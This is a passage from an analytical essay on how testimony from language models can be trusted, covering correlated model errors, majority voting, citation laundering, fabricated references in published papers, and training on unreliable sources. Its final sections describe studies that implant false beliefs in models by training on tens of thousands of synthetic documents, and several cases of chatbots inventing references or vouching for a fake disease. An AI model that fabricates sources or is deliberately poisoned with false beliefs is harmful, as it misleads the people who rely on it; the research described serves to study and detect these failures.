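A claim on Wikipedia can also end up supported by a source that copied it from Wikipedia. In 2014 an anonymous editor wrote in the article on the British comedian Dave Gorman that he had taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim for charity. When someone questioned this, an editor cited an article in *The Northern Echo*, a regional newspaper. The newspaper had published it after the claim appeared on Wikipedia, and had probably taken the claim from there. Gorman denied the story on his television show in 2016.

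The dates give this loop away, because a source can't be the origin of a claim that is older than it is. But even a known error can be hard to remove once a respected publisher has printed it. In 2009 someone gave the release year of the Casio F-91W watch on Wikipedia as 1991, and the BBC repeated this in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the year was 1989, but the BBC's reputation kept the wrong date in place until a television station's website reported on the mistake in 2019. A chatbot that answers from its weights normally gives no dates for its sources, so the reader can't even look for this clue. (Papers that don't exist can gain citations in a similar way.)

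### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two public collections of results on multiple-choice questions. The first, Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. The second, from the platform Hugging Face, had 349 models and questions with up to ten options. There the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

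Models were more likely to share wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were of similar size. On Hugging Face, agreement was about seven percentage points higher between models from the same company and about eight points higher between models with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those features. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

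Random choice is a weak baseline because a multiple-choice question usually has one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others, and people who have never met will choose it too. The figures show that two models shouldn't count as two independent witnesses, but they don't measure how much of the similarity comes from shared training text. Some of it could come from distillation.

A more direct measure of the lost evidence comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

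n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main group had five openly available models, each judging in two ways, for ten judges in all. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

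At that correlation, when one of two judges with 92% accuracy is wrong, the other is wrong too about 60% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right rises from 92% to about 95%, compared with over 99% if their errors were independent. A second opinion from another leading model therefore helps, but much less than it seems to.

Choosing a model from a different company isn't a reliable way to get an independent opinion, either. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models shared with each other. Errors overlapped much less between the leading models and the weaker, openly available ones. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. This fits the argument of *Value of independence between experts* that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints accept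 fewer false hypotheses. But a more independent group isn't always more accurate. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Models may also converge when a question has no right answer, but this is less certain. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, reported that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor involving time, their answers fell into two main groups, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and none of the more than thirty other images was common enough to form a second main group. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Jiang and colleagues had collected no human answers, so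 their study can't show that people would have been more original. In any case, a popular metaphor isn't a mistake, so these results are little help in judging how far to trust models that agree on a fact.

### Taking a vote

If models' errors overlap this much, the most common answer among several models may be no better than one model's answer. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested this on five sets of questions whose answers are hard to check. Polling was not consistently more accurate than a single answer, even with 25 times as much computing.

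A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. This comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because a user may not know beforehand which model is best. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) tested questions that offered both a plausible falsehood and a noncommittal answer such as "I don't know". The majority vote picked the falsehood 36.4% of the time, and the best single model picked it 33.7% of the time. A method trained to weigh the models' answers reduced this to 26.1%, so agreement can be useful to someone who has learned how to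 interpret it.

Mathematics is a clear exception. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write twelve solutions to each of 30 competition problems. Its most common answer was right for 11 problems. Liu then had four models from different companies solve each problem separately, and chose the answer most of them reached. That answer was right for 17 problems, which is also the number of problems for which at least one of the twelve solutions was right. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the same method improved accuracy only from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be chance.

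Liu's explanation is that wrong answers in mathematics vary widely. Two models that each make a mistake in a long calculation will seldom arrive at the same wrong number. In Liu's simplest formula, the chance that M models all give the same wrong answer is the chance that they are all wrong multiplied by sᴹ, where s is the chance that a model picks the most tempting wrong answer when it is wrong. If four models are all wrong at once 10% of the time and s is 0.5, they agree on a wrong answer about 0.6% of the time. If s is 0.9, they do so 6.6% of the time. In Liu's tests, the models never all gave the same wrong answer on the competition problems, but they did on 3% of the science questions and 14% of the general-knowledge questions.

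These results fit Goldman's argument well. A model that works through a calculation reaches the answer independently, like a second eyewitness, even if it learned mathematics from the same books as the others, whereas a model that recalls the time of a flood relies only on what it read. If the tourism page were the only source for the time in every model's training text, s would be close to 1, and a vote would return the time given on that page.

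A reductionist can also keep a track record of how often agreement is right. A student could ask three chatbots when a hundred events as obscure as the flood happened, then check the answers against an archive. The share of unanimous answers that are right would already reflect any errors the chatbots have in common. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar check for model judges, using a small set of trusted examples.

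### An encyclopedia that chatbots write and cite

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in late 2025, involves many of these problems. According to Techdirt, it began as a copy of Wikipedia, and Musk's language model, Grok, adds details and more articles. By August 2026 it had 5.9 million pages. Other AI systems now cite it. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the marketing software company Ahrefs counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia, compared with 24.9 million of Wikipedia. That is only about 1.4% as many, and the figures come secondhand from a trade site, but they show that chatbots use pages another chatbot wrote.

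A claim can therefore go from a Wikipedia editor to Grok, from Grok's page to another company's chatbot, and from there to a person who posts it on a website. If Grok finds that website when it next writes about the subject, the claim returns to Grok with an additional source. The citation counts are evidence for the step from Grok's page to the other chatbot, but they don't show how often a false claim gets all the way back to Grok.

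Readers can mistake agreement with Grokipedia for independent confirmation. Where Grokipedia has kept Wikipedia's text, the two will agree because they are the same source. Where Grok has added something, Grok's answer in a chat window may match it because the same model produced both.

Corrections don't spread between models as easily as claims do. Techdirt quotes an investigation by the website Lawfare, which found that Grokipedia had in effect stopped accepting updates in April 2026. Lawfare's team submitted the news that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had gone public on 12 June. The page didn't mention this, and other users' requests to add it had been waiting since the next day. Two chatbots that relied on that page could have agreed, wrongly, that SpaceX was still a private company.

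Grokipedia can also add evidence. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, finds that it is good at turning up details from obscure parts of the internet. If Grok found and linked to the newspaper's original report of the flood, the student could reach the woman's account without going through the tourism page. But the evidence would be in the report, so ten more chatbots repeating Grokipedia's summary of it would add nothing.

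## How invented claims acquire real-looking sources

A claim can look well supported even when its source doesn't exist. Suppose a model writing about the river town cites a history of local floods that nobody wrote. A blogger copies the reference, and then an essay cites both the blog and the book. Anyone who searches for the title now finds it in three places. This is citation laundering, in which an unsupported claim gains respectable-looking sources because people or models cite it.

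The book's nonexistence gives readers a reason to stop trusting any claim that rests on it, but only if they find out. Trusting testimony by default works well only if hearers tend to notice such problems. Requiring positive reasons for trust doesn't fully protect readers either, because those reasons are often a journal's name, a reference or an official-looking identifier, and laundering supplies all of these.

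### A phantom paper from before chatbots

*GhostCite* (2026) notes that early research on citation errors had already found references to sources that didn't exist. A well-documented example is "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000 by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. The publisher Elsevier made it up to show authors how to format a reference. In October 2017, Harzing and Kroonenberg found 398 works citing it in the Web of Science, a large citation database (*The mystery of the phantom reference*, 2017).

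Nearly 90% of those works were conference papers, mostly from Procedia, an Elsevier series. Conference organisers gave authors a template that ended with the phantom as a sample reference. Harzing and Kroonenberg concluded that some authors typed their own text over the template and forgot to delete the sample. Fewer than 0.5% of about 85,000 Procedia papers contained the mistake, but that was enough to make the phantom look influential.

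A leftover sample reference does little harm unless a claim depends on it. Harzing and Kroonenberg could open twelve of the most-cited papers in the group, and in eight of them the phantom reference appeared to support a statement on an unrelated subject, such as blood pressure or semiconductors. They suspected that numbered references had hidden the mistake, since readers of the main text see only a number, and that a software fault may have contributed.

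The people who wrote, reviewed and edited each paper could have looked the article up. The only real journal with a similar name began in 2002, two years after the supposed publication date. Kroonenberg looked for the article because the first author's name was almost the same as a former colleague's. No language model was involved in this case, so it is a baseline for what human copying can do alone.

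### A nonsense phrase that models learned

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is the name of a laboratory technique that doesn't exist. The phrase may have come from a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" on the left directly opposite "electron microscopy" on the right. Software that reads straight across the page would join them. Retraction Watch, which reports on errors and fraud in science, credits this explanation to Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fake papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces the fault to the scans of two papers from the 1950s. Whoever digitised them could have compared the text with the printed page.

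The phrase next appeared in the English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues suggest a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. The authors or any reviewer who knew about microscopes could have caught the mistake. A translation error would explain these two papers even if nobody had misread the old columns.

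To find out when models had picked up the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets from the original papers and looked at how each model continued the text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. After comparing what they knew about the models' training data, they concluded that the phrase had most likely reached the models through Common Crawl.

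This is good evidence that the phrase reached GPT-3's weights, because GPT-3 could not search the web. It is less certain when the phrase first entered a model. GPT-2 is less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, so it might have been trained on the phrase without retaining it.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. Models may have helped it spread, but the tests don't show that they did, because people can copy a phrase too. The paper that first attracted attention was published in 2022. A Russian chemist noticed its odd wording and commented on it that November on PubPeer, a site for discussing published research. The paper matched a Farsi advertisement on the messaging app Telegram that offered authorship, which suggests it came from a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent papers. The publisher, Springer Nature, retracted it in 2024, citing compromised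 peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases.

Elsevier at first defended the phrase's use in a 2024 paper about cellulose that bacteria made from date syrup. Someone had already pointed out a reason to doubt the phrase, but the journal's editor-in-chief, the person best placed to act on it, accepted the phrase as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

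### An invented disease that chatbots repeated

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would filter it out. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they posted two blog articles and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed).

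The team filled the preprints with signs that they were fake. The lead author's name meant "lying loser", the team thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements, and the listed funders included the Lord of the Rings. At least one paper included a statement that it was entirely made up. The preprint server could have refused the preprints but removed them only later.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions described discoloured eyelids without naming the disease, so a person could have received this diagnosis without having heard of bixonimania.

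The OECD's incident database has an AI-written entry, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, that attributes the chatbots' answers to their training data but gives no evidence. Most of the answers more likely came from web retrieval, because they appeared within months of the preprints and developers usually stop collecting training text well before they release a model. Copilot also searches the web. The case shows that chatbots repeated a false claim they could find online, but not that the claim had entered any model's weights.

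The answers also changed over time. Futurism reports that in 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to the journal *Nature* as probably made up, then described it as real a few days later. Different search results or random word choice could cause this change.

Three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website. The newsletter AI Central reports that their paper used one preprint as evidence of an emerging condition linked to blue light and was retracted on 30 March 2026. We don't know whether the researchers found the preprint through a chatbot, but they can't have read it carefully.

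A reference normally gives only an author, a title, a date and a place of publication. Someone reading the *Cureus* paper saw a citation in a peer-reviewed journal but not the preprint's mention of the Starship Enterprise, which was an obvious reason to doubt the preprint. The paper's reviewers, its editor or any reader could have found that mention by opening the source.

### A paper its author never wrote

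In December 2025 Ben Williamson, who studies education at the University of Edinburgh and edits an academic journal, came across a manuscript that cited a 2021 article, "Education governance and datafication", that Williamson was credited with but never wrote. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) explains that the reference looked plausible because Williamson writes about these subjects and has published in the journal it named. A quick search found the same title with a different journal and year, and with Nelli Piattoeva, a real collaborator of Williamson's, listed as co-author.

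Google Scholar helped make the phantom paper look real. Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it sometimes creates an entry from the reference alone. Such entries can be useful for real works that exist only in print, but an invented paper can also get one, and the entry collects citations like any other. The phantom's entry had 43 citations. A researcher who sees it might reasonably assume that the paper exists but isn't available online.

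Tay, a librarian, asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page from another journal, but that page only cited the paper. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question. ChatGPT was relying on retrieval in these tests, and it treated a citation of the paper as proof that the paper existed.

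A later study, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, examined 137 works connected with the phantom reference. The invented references recombined real authors, journals, dates and keywords, and nearly 30% were duplicates. If everyone had copied the same reference, most versions would match, so the variety suggests that models often generated new versions from the same likely details.

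The study also had a model write ten essays on datafication and school governance. In those essays, 9.2% of the references were invented, and one exactly matched the most common version of the phantom. This makes the duplicates harder to interpret, because a duplicate can come from a person copying a reference list, a model finding the phantom online, or a model inventing the same reference again.

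No one has shown that a model learned this phantom reference from the papers that cite it. Tay thinks such references are too rare in training text to have much effect, but knows of no study that has tested this. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, which would point to human error, but they come from very poor publications and the dates may be false.

Every author who cited the nonexistent paper could have tried to open it, but many researchers don't do this even with real papers. Tay mentions a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read the original. Williamson spotted the fake without having to search, but most invented references never reach the one person who could recognise them so easily.

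### Two experts who don't exist

The website of a Spanish-language guide to volcanoes describes Dr Elena Vasquez as having spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo and Dr Marcus Chen as a veteran of eleven eruptions, but both people are invented. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced the names to Claude by giving it 30 prompts that asked for a fictional expert. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its answers. Both names appeared in 23% of the answers to 30 other prompts that asked for two experts.

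Other models tend to produce different names. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne 93% of the time. Newer Claude models produce the names common in older versions less often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced the pair. Readers who know these patterns have a reason to doubt a page by Dr Vasquez, but most don't know them. If a person was running the volcano site, they could have asked for proof that its experts existed.

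Papers credited to invented experts have also received DOIs, the permanent identifiers that researchers associate with published work. Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives one to every upload. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journals that don't exist and found 1,655 records of papers supposedly published in them. The records listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite, which registers DOIs, registered 99% of theirs in March or April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the search hadn't included her name.

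The evidence that Claude wrote these papers is modest. The name Liam Chen appeared on 74 of them, but it wasn't a default name for any model in the tests. Real people are also called Elena Vasquez, although in the cases they document, Brzozowski and Chung found no one by that name in the stated field at the stated institution.

Zenodo or a reader could have checked whether the journals existed, and anyone can compare a paper's claimed date with DataCite's timestamp. But a reader has to know that a DOI shows only that someone registered a record, not that anyone reviewed it. By May 2026 the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the records, and Brzozowski and Chung had found no sign of real papers citing them.

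Dr Elena Rodriguez, an invented person whose name Claude previously used by default, is the clearest evidence that an invention can pass from one model into another's weights. In earlier work, Brzozowski and colleagues studied models that had been further trained on text written by Claude. They compared each model's next-word probabilities before and after this training, then exaggerated the difference to bring out what the training had added. Dr Rodriguez appeared across five unrelated subjects. Claude had used her name repeatedly in its text, and the other models had learned it.

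The developers who supplied that text could have noticed that the same doctor kept appearing, but only if they compared the different collections. The experiment used synthetic data, so it doesn't show how often models learn invented people from web pages. It also recovered a name, not a factual claim. Still, a model that has learned to treat Dr Rodriguez as a typical expert could easily attribute a false claim to her.

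### How often models invent references

A reference has a rigid format, which makes it easy to imitate. *GhostCite* explains that models pick authors, journals and technical terms that often occur together in a field and combine them into a paper that doesn't exist. The result can look exactly like a real reference.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and checked the results against three databases. Most of the models were small or fairly old, and they answered without searching. The share of references that Naser classed as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are weak evidence of how a leading model that searches would perform, but they show what can happen when a model answers from its weights.

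The rates are probably somewhat too high. In a check of 75 references that Naser had classed as invented, 8 turned out to be real. A model with web access did the checking, so this correction is uncertain too.

Every model invented more references when asked for recent work than when asked for foundational work. This makes sense, because a famous old paper appears in thousands of reference lists and a new one in only a few. In an earlier study that Naser describes, Linardon and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o, which invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. A model would probably do even worse if asked for sources on a flood in one town.

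Naser also found that when at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. Agreement helps identify real references because most invented ones vary, but some recur, like the phantom paper on datafication.

### How many reach published papers

Authors can remove invented references before they publish, so these should be much rarer in published work than in these tests. Two large audits in 2026 tried to measure the published rate. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

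Zhao and colleagues searched two databases for each title and found matches for 95.1%. They then used a model to set aside references to non-academic sources and repair titles that software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

A reference to a real paper can fail to match any database record, since databases have gaps and authors make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the rate of unmatched references before chatbots as a baseline. That rate was fairly stable until late 2022, and they attributed the later increase to models. By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law.

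From these figures, Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. Their data ended in August, so the estimate assumes the trend continued. Almost two thirds of the estimated total for August came from PubMed Central, where they examined only a sample.

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) published the other audit, *Fabricated citations*, as a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They checked open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, comparing 97.1 million references with the records for their attached PubMed identifiers. They used software and a Claude model to screen out formatting errors, then searched four databases for the remaining references.

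Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers from early 2026 it was one in 277. When three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries, the detection system's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may not be inventions. Topaz and colleagues didn't measure how many invented references the system missed.

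The *Lancet* audit probably missed many invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that PubMed Central gained 8,140 in August 2025, twice what the audit found in more than three years. The audit left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. Topaz and colleagues describe these as mainly websites, books and other unindexed material, but invented papers should fall into this group too, because they have no identifiers of their own. The audit could catch an invented reference only if a person or software had attached another paper's identifier to it.

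The larger estimate could be too high, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise it. The size of this effect is unclear. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education papers, notes that ordinary mistakes in otherwise sound work make invented references harder to identify. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum and the larger one as a rough estimate.

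Neither audit can prove that language models caused the rise. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues also considered paper mills and changes in which journals the archive includes as possible causes. They found 11 papers in one surgical journal with the same two core authors and 15 invented references on fashionable topics such as gene editing. Paper mills can also use language models, so those two explanations overlap.

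The timing supports a large role for models. Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, and a paper usually takes several months to go from submission to publication. Zhao and colleagues also found more invented references in the arXiv fields where the wording of abstracts suggested heavier use of models (a moderate correlation of 0.44). Other fields show similar growth. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 papers with invented references at major language-technology conferences in 2024 (0.28% of papers) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%).

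Most of the affected papers are hard to spot. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from papers with only a small share of unmatched references. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had just one or two. A reviewer who looks up a few references from a long list will usually miss a single invented one. Checking five at random from a list of 40, for example, gives only a 12.5% chance of finding it.

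### How few anyone catches or corrects

Moderators and reviewers stop only a minority of invented references. On arXiv, the manuscripts that moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of those they accepted, but Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of invented references still got through. Moderators don't normally check reference lists, so they probably rejected these papers for other faults.

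Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review, even though the authors, reviewers and editors had all had another chance to look them up. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes the same problem in an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal, in which at least nine of the 31 references didn't exist or had the wrong authors or journal.

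Readers sometimes notice invented references. Retraction Watch reports that a hunch about a paper on bowel surgery led a librarian to search for its 14 references, and 12 of them didn't exist. The search required no medical knowledge. The author then supplied a second list, which contained more non-existent papers, and later a third with real ones.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that, by the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the affected papers. Many of these papers were recent, so some publishers may not have known about the problem. But other papers had already cited some of the invented references, and some of the references had appeared in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments.

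Editors and researchers disagree about what publishers should do with papers that contain invented references. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the former journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argue for retracting any such paper, because authors are responsible for everything they publish. Topaz would retract a paper if its conclusions depend on the invented references, and correct it if it has one or two incidental ones. In one paper in the audit, on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented.

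Topaz's distinction suits a reader who wants to know whether the paper's findings still stand. Retraction would give authors a stronger reason to check, but would also remove sound results. Either way, a correction to one paper doesn't reach the papers that copied its references. (Labels and registries might help with this.)

Repeated citation also makes an invented reference harder to detect. In their last step, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title. This rule avoids accusing authors who cite obscure but genuine books. However, it could also have accepted "Education governance and datafication" as a real paper because so many people had cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that appear only in other papers' references.

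Both audits also leave out real papers that don't support the claims attached to them. Mohammad Hosseini, an AI ethics researcher interviewed by Retraction Watch, thinks inaccurate and biased citations are a bigger problem than invented ones, and Zhao and colleagues agree that misused sources are more common and harder to detect. For example, a page on the flood could cite the real newspaper article for a death toll that the article never gave. A database search would confirm that the article exists, so only someone who read it would discover the mistake.

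## Can a model in training tell good sources from bad?

Papers with invented references can end up in training data, and a model then receives their false claims. The harm these claims do depends partly on whether training gives bad sources less weight than good ones.

Philosophers have long argued about small children, who are in a similar position. The standard objection to reductionism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Robert Audi among others, is that a three-year-old can't have independent reasons to trust her parents. She hasn't lived long enough to check more than a few of their reports. If reductionists are right, she isn't justified in believing her father when he says the berries in the garden are poisonous, but most people think she is.

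### A hearer with nothing but reports

A model trained only on text has even less evidence to judge by than the child, who can at least look into the garden and see that there are berries. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* cites a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages. If one islander writes that a storm has flattened her hut, the octopus can compare her message with other messages, but it can't look at the hut.

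Comparing messages is still useful. If a hundred newspapers give one date for an election and a blog gives another, a model will probably learn the newspapers' date. For a strict reductionist, though, this only checks testimony against more testimony, as in the circle of Alice, Bill and Carly, and a text-only model has nothing else to check it against.

If we suppose that models have beliefs, a strict reductionist would have to say that a text-only model isn't justified in any belief it gets from its training text. Fricker's exemption for children doesn't help much, because children grow up and gather experience of their own, whereas more text gives a model only more reports. The encyclopedia describes another compromise that suits models better, in which the hearer needs just enough reason to make trust not irrational, provided that the speaker really is reliable. Agreement among documents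 might supply that much reason, and their reliability would depend on how well the developer chose them.

An anti-reductionist lets the model believe testimony by default. Reid thought people have a sense of when not to trust what they are told, and believing by default is dangerous if the model lacks that sense. We need experiments to find out whether training produces anything similar.

Tools and images give a model something other than reports. A model can run a piece of code to check whether it works instead of relying on the manual. A photograph of the river could show that the flood wall is down, but not that it fell at four. Reynolds likewise expects images to help with some perceptual tasks before they help with precise measurement. But a model mostly uses tools while answering, after training has shaped its weights. Tools can therefore help it catch a false claim it has learned,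 but they do less to stop it from learning the claim.

### Learning which label to trust

Training to predict text doesn't directly reward truth. *TruthfulQA* (2021) pointed out that it can even reward a false answer if that answer is common in the training text, and that making models larger would not solve the problem. However, predicting text well may require some sensitivity to sources, because a Wikipedia article is usually more helpful for predicting what many other documents say than a post on an anonymous message board.

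In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages.

In the first stage, the training text contained definitions of aliases and, in separate documents, questions and answers about the same aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and those with the second never did. For example, if a definition with the first tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag.

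The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model did better on the ones introduced with the reliable tag, although the second stage did not reward it for treating the tags differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference small but significant. It became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and was larger in bigger ones.

When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen. This is hard to explain, but the model may have learned to discount the bad source more than to favour the good one. When the researchers combined the two stages, the model did best on definitions with the reliable tag.

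The model also relied on a tag when the tag was wrong. In one variant, 95% of the definitions with the first tag were true, and 95% of those with the second tag were false. The model took in the false definitions with the first tag more than the true definitions with the second.

This resembles the track record that reductionists ask for, but it consists only of agreement with other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could earn the same trust if enough documents supported them. The model also seems to have kept no usable record of its sources. In the standard version of the experiment, simple classifiers applied to its internal activity couldn't identify which tag had introduced an alias. If a source later proved unreliable, there would be no obvious way to reduce the model's reliance on what it had learned from that source.

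Tags can also help a model store facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on text that was seven-eighths junk. The junk greatly reduced how many useful facts a model could store, unless training went on much longer. They then put a special token at the start of every useful document, with no explanation of what it meant. With the token, a model exposed to each fact 300 times stored about as much as one exposed to each fact 100 times without junk.

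Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name and suggest that developers could put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. Their junk data was hard to learn because its facts rarely recurred, not because the facts were false, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to avoid a site that repeats the same mistakes. In the flood example, a domain name would distinguish the newspaper's article from the tourism page. It wouldn't show that a model had written the tourism page or that the time on that page came from the newspaper.

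### Implanting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make models believe false claims. For each of 24 claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had a model write about 40,000 documents in which the claim was true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture. The documents for one claim cost between $16 and $80, depending on which model wrote them.

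For most claims, the false belief affected much more than the trained model's answers to direct questions. The model also used it when writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually kept the belief when the researchers warned that its training had included something false, and when another model argued against the belief for four turns. In a separate test with a reasoning model, thinking for longer made almost no difference.

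Slocum and colleagues also tested whether it mattered who seemed to be speaking, by rewriting the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, invented but believable, or absent. None of these changes had a strong effect. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the model's belief in the claim somewhat on some tests. Stating the claim clearly and consistently across the documents mattered much more than making them look realistic, even though the first drafts contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]".

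Two differences may explain why this result seems to conflict with the tag experiment. In the first stage of that experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues taught the model that one tag went with true statements, while Slocum and colleagues' documents gave the model no evidence that famous institutions are more accurate. Those documents also all agreed with one another, and a speaker's reputation matters most when reports conflict.

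Models had some protection against implausible claims. Those that contradict basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were harder to implant and easier to dislodge. One model used the false law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability a model assigned to a false claim before training explained about 60% of the variation in how well the claim took hold. This resembles Hume's advice to demand more from a witness whose report contradicts experience, except that the model's "experience" is earlier text. The same protection wouldn't apply to an error in an ordinary detail, such as the time of the flood.

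Belief usually developed after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and in ordinary training text true reports often compete with the false ones, so these results don't show that one false web page would have the same effect.

A model can also learn to give a false answer without using it much in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. Asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a game where the right choice depended on the same fact, they made the matching wrong choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents spread a belief into related tasks much better than training on paraphrases of one text, which may explain part of the difference.

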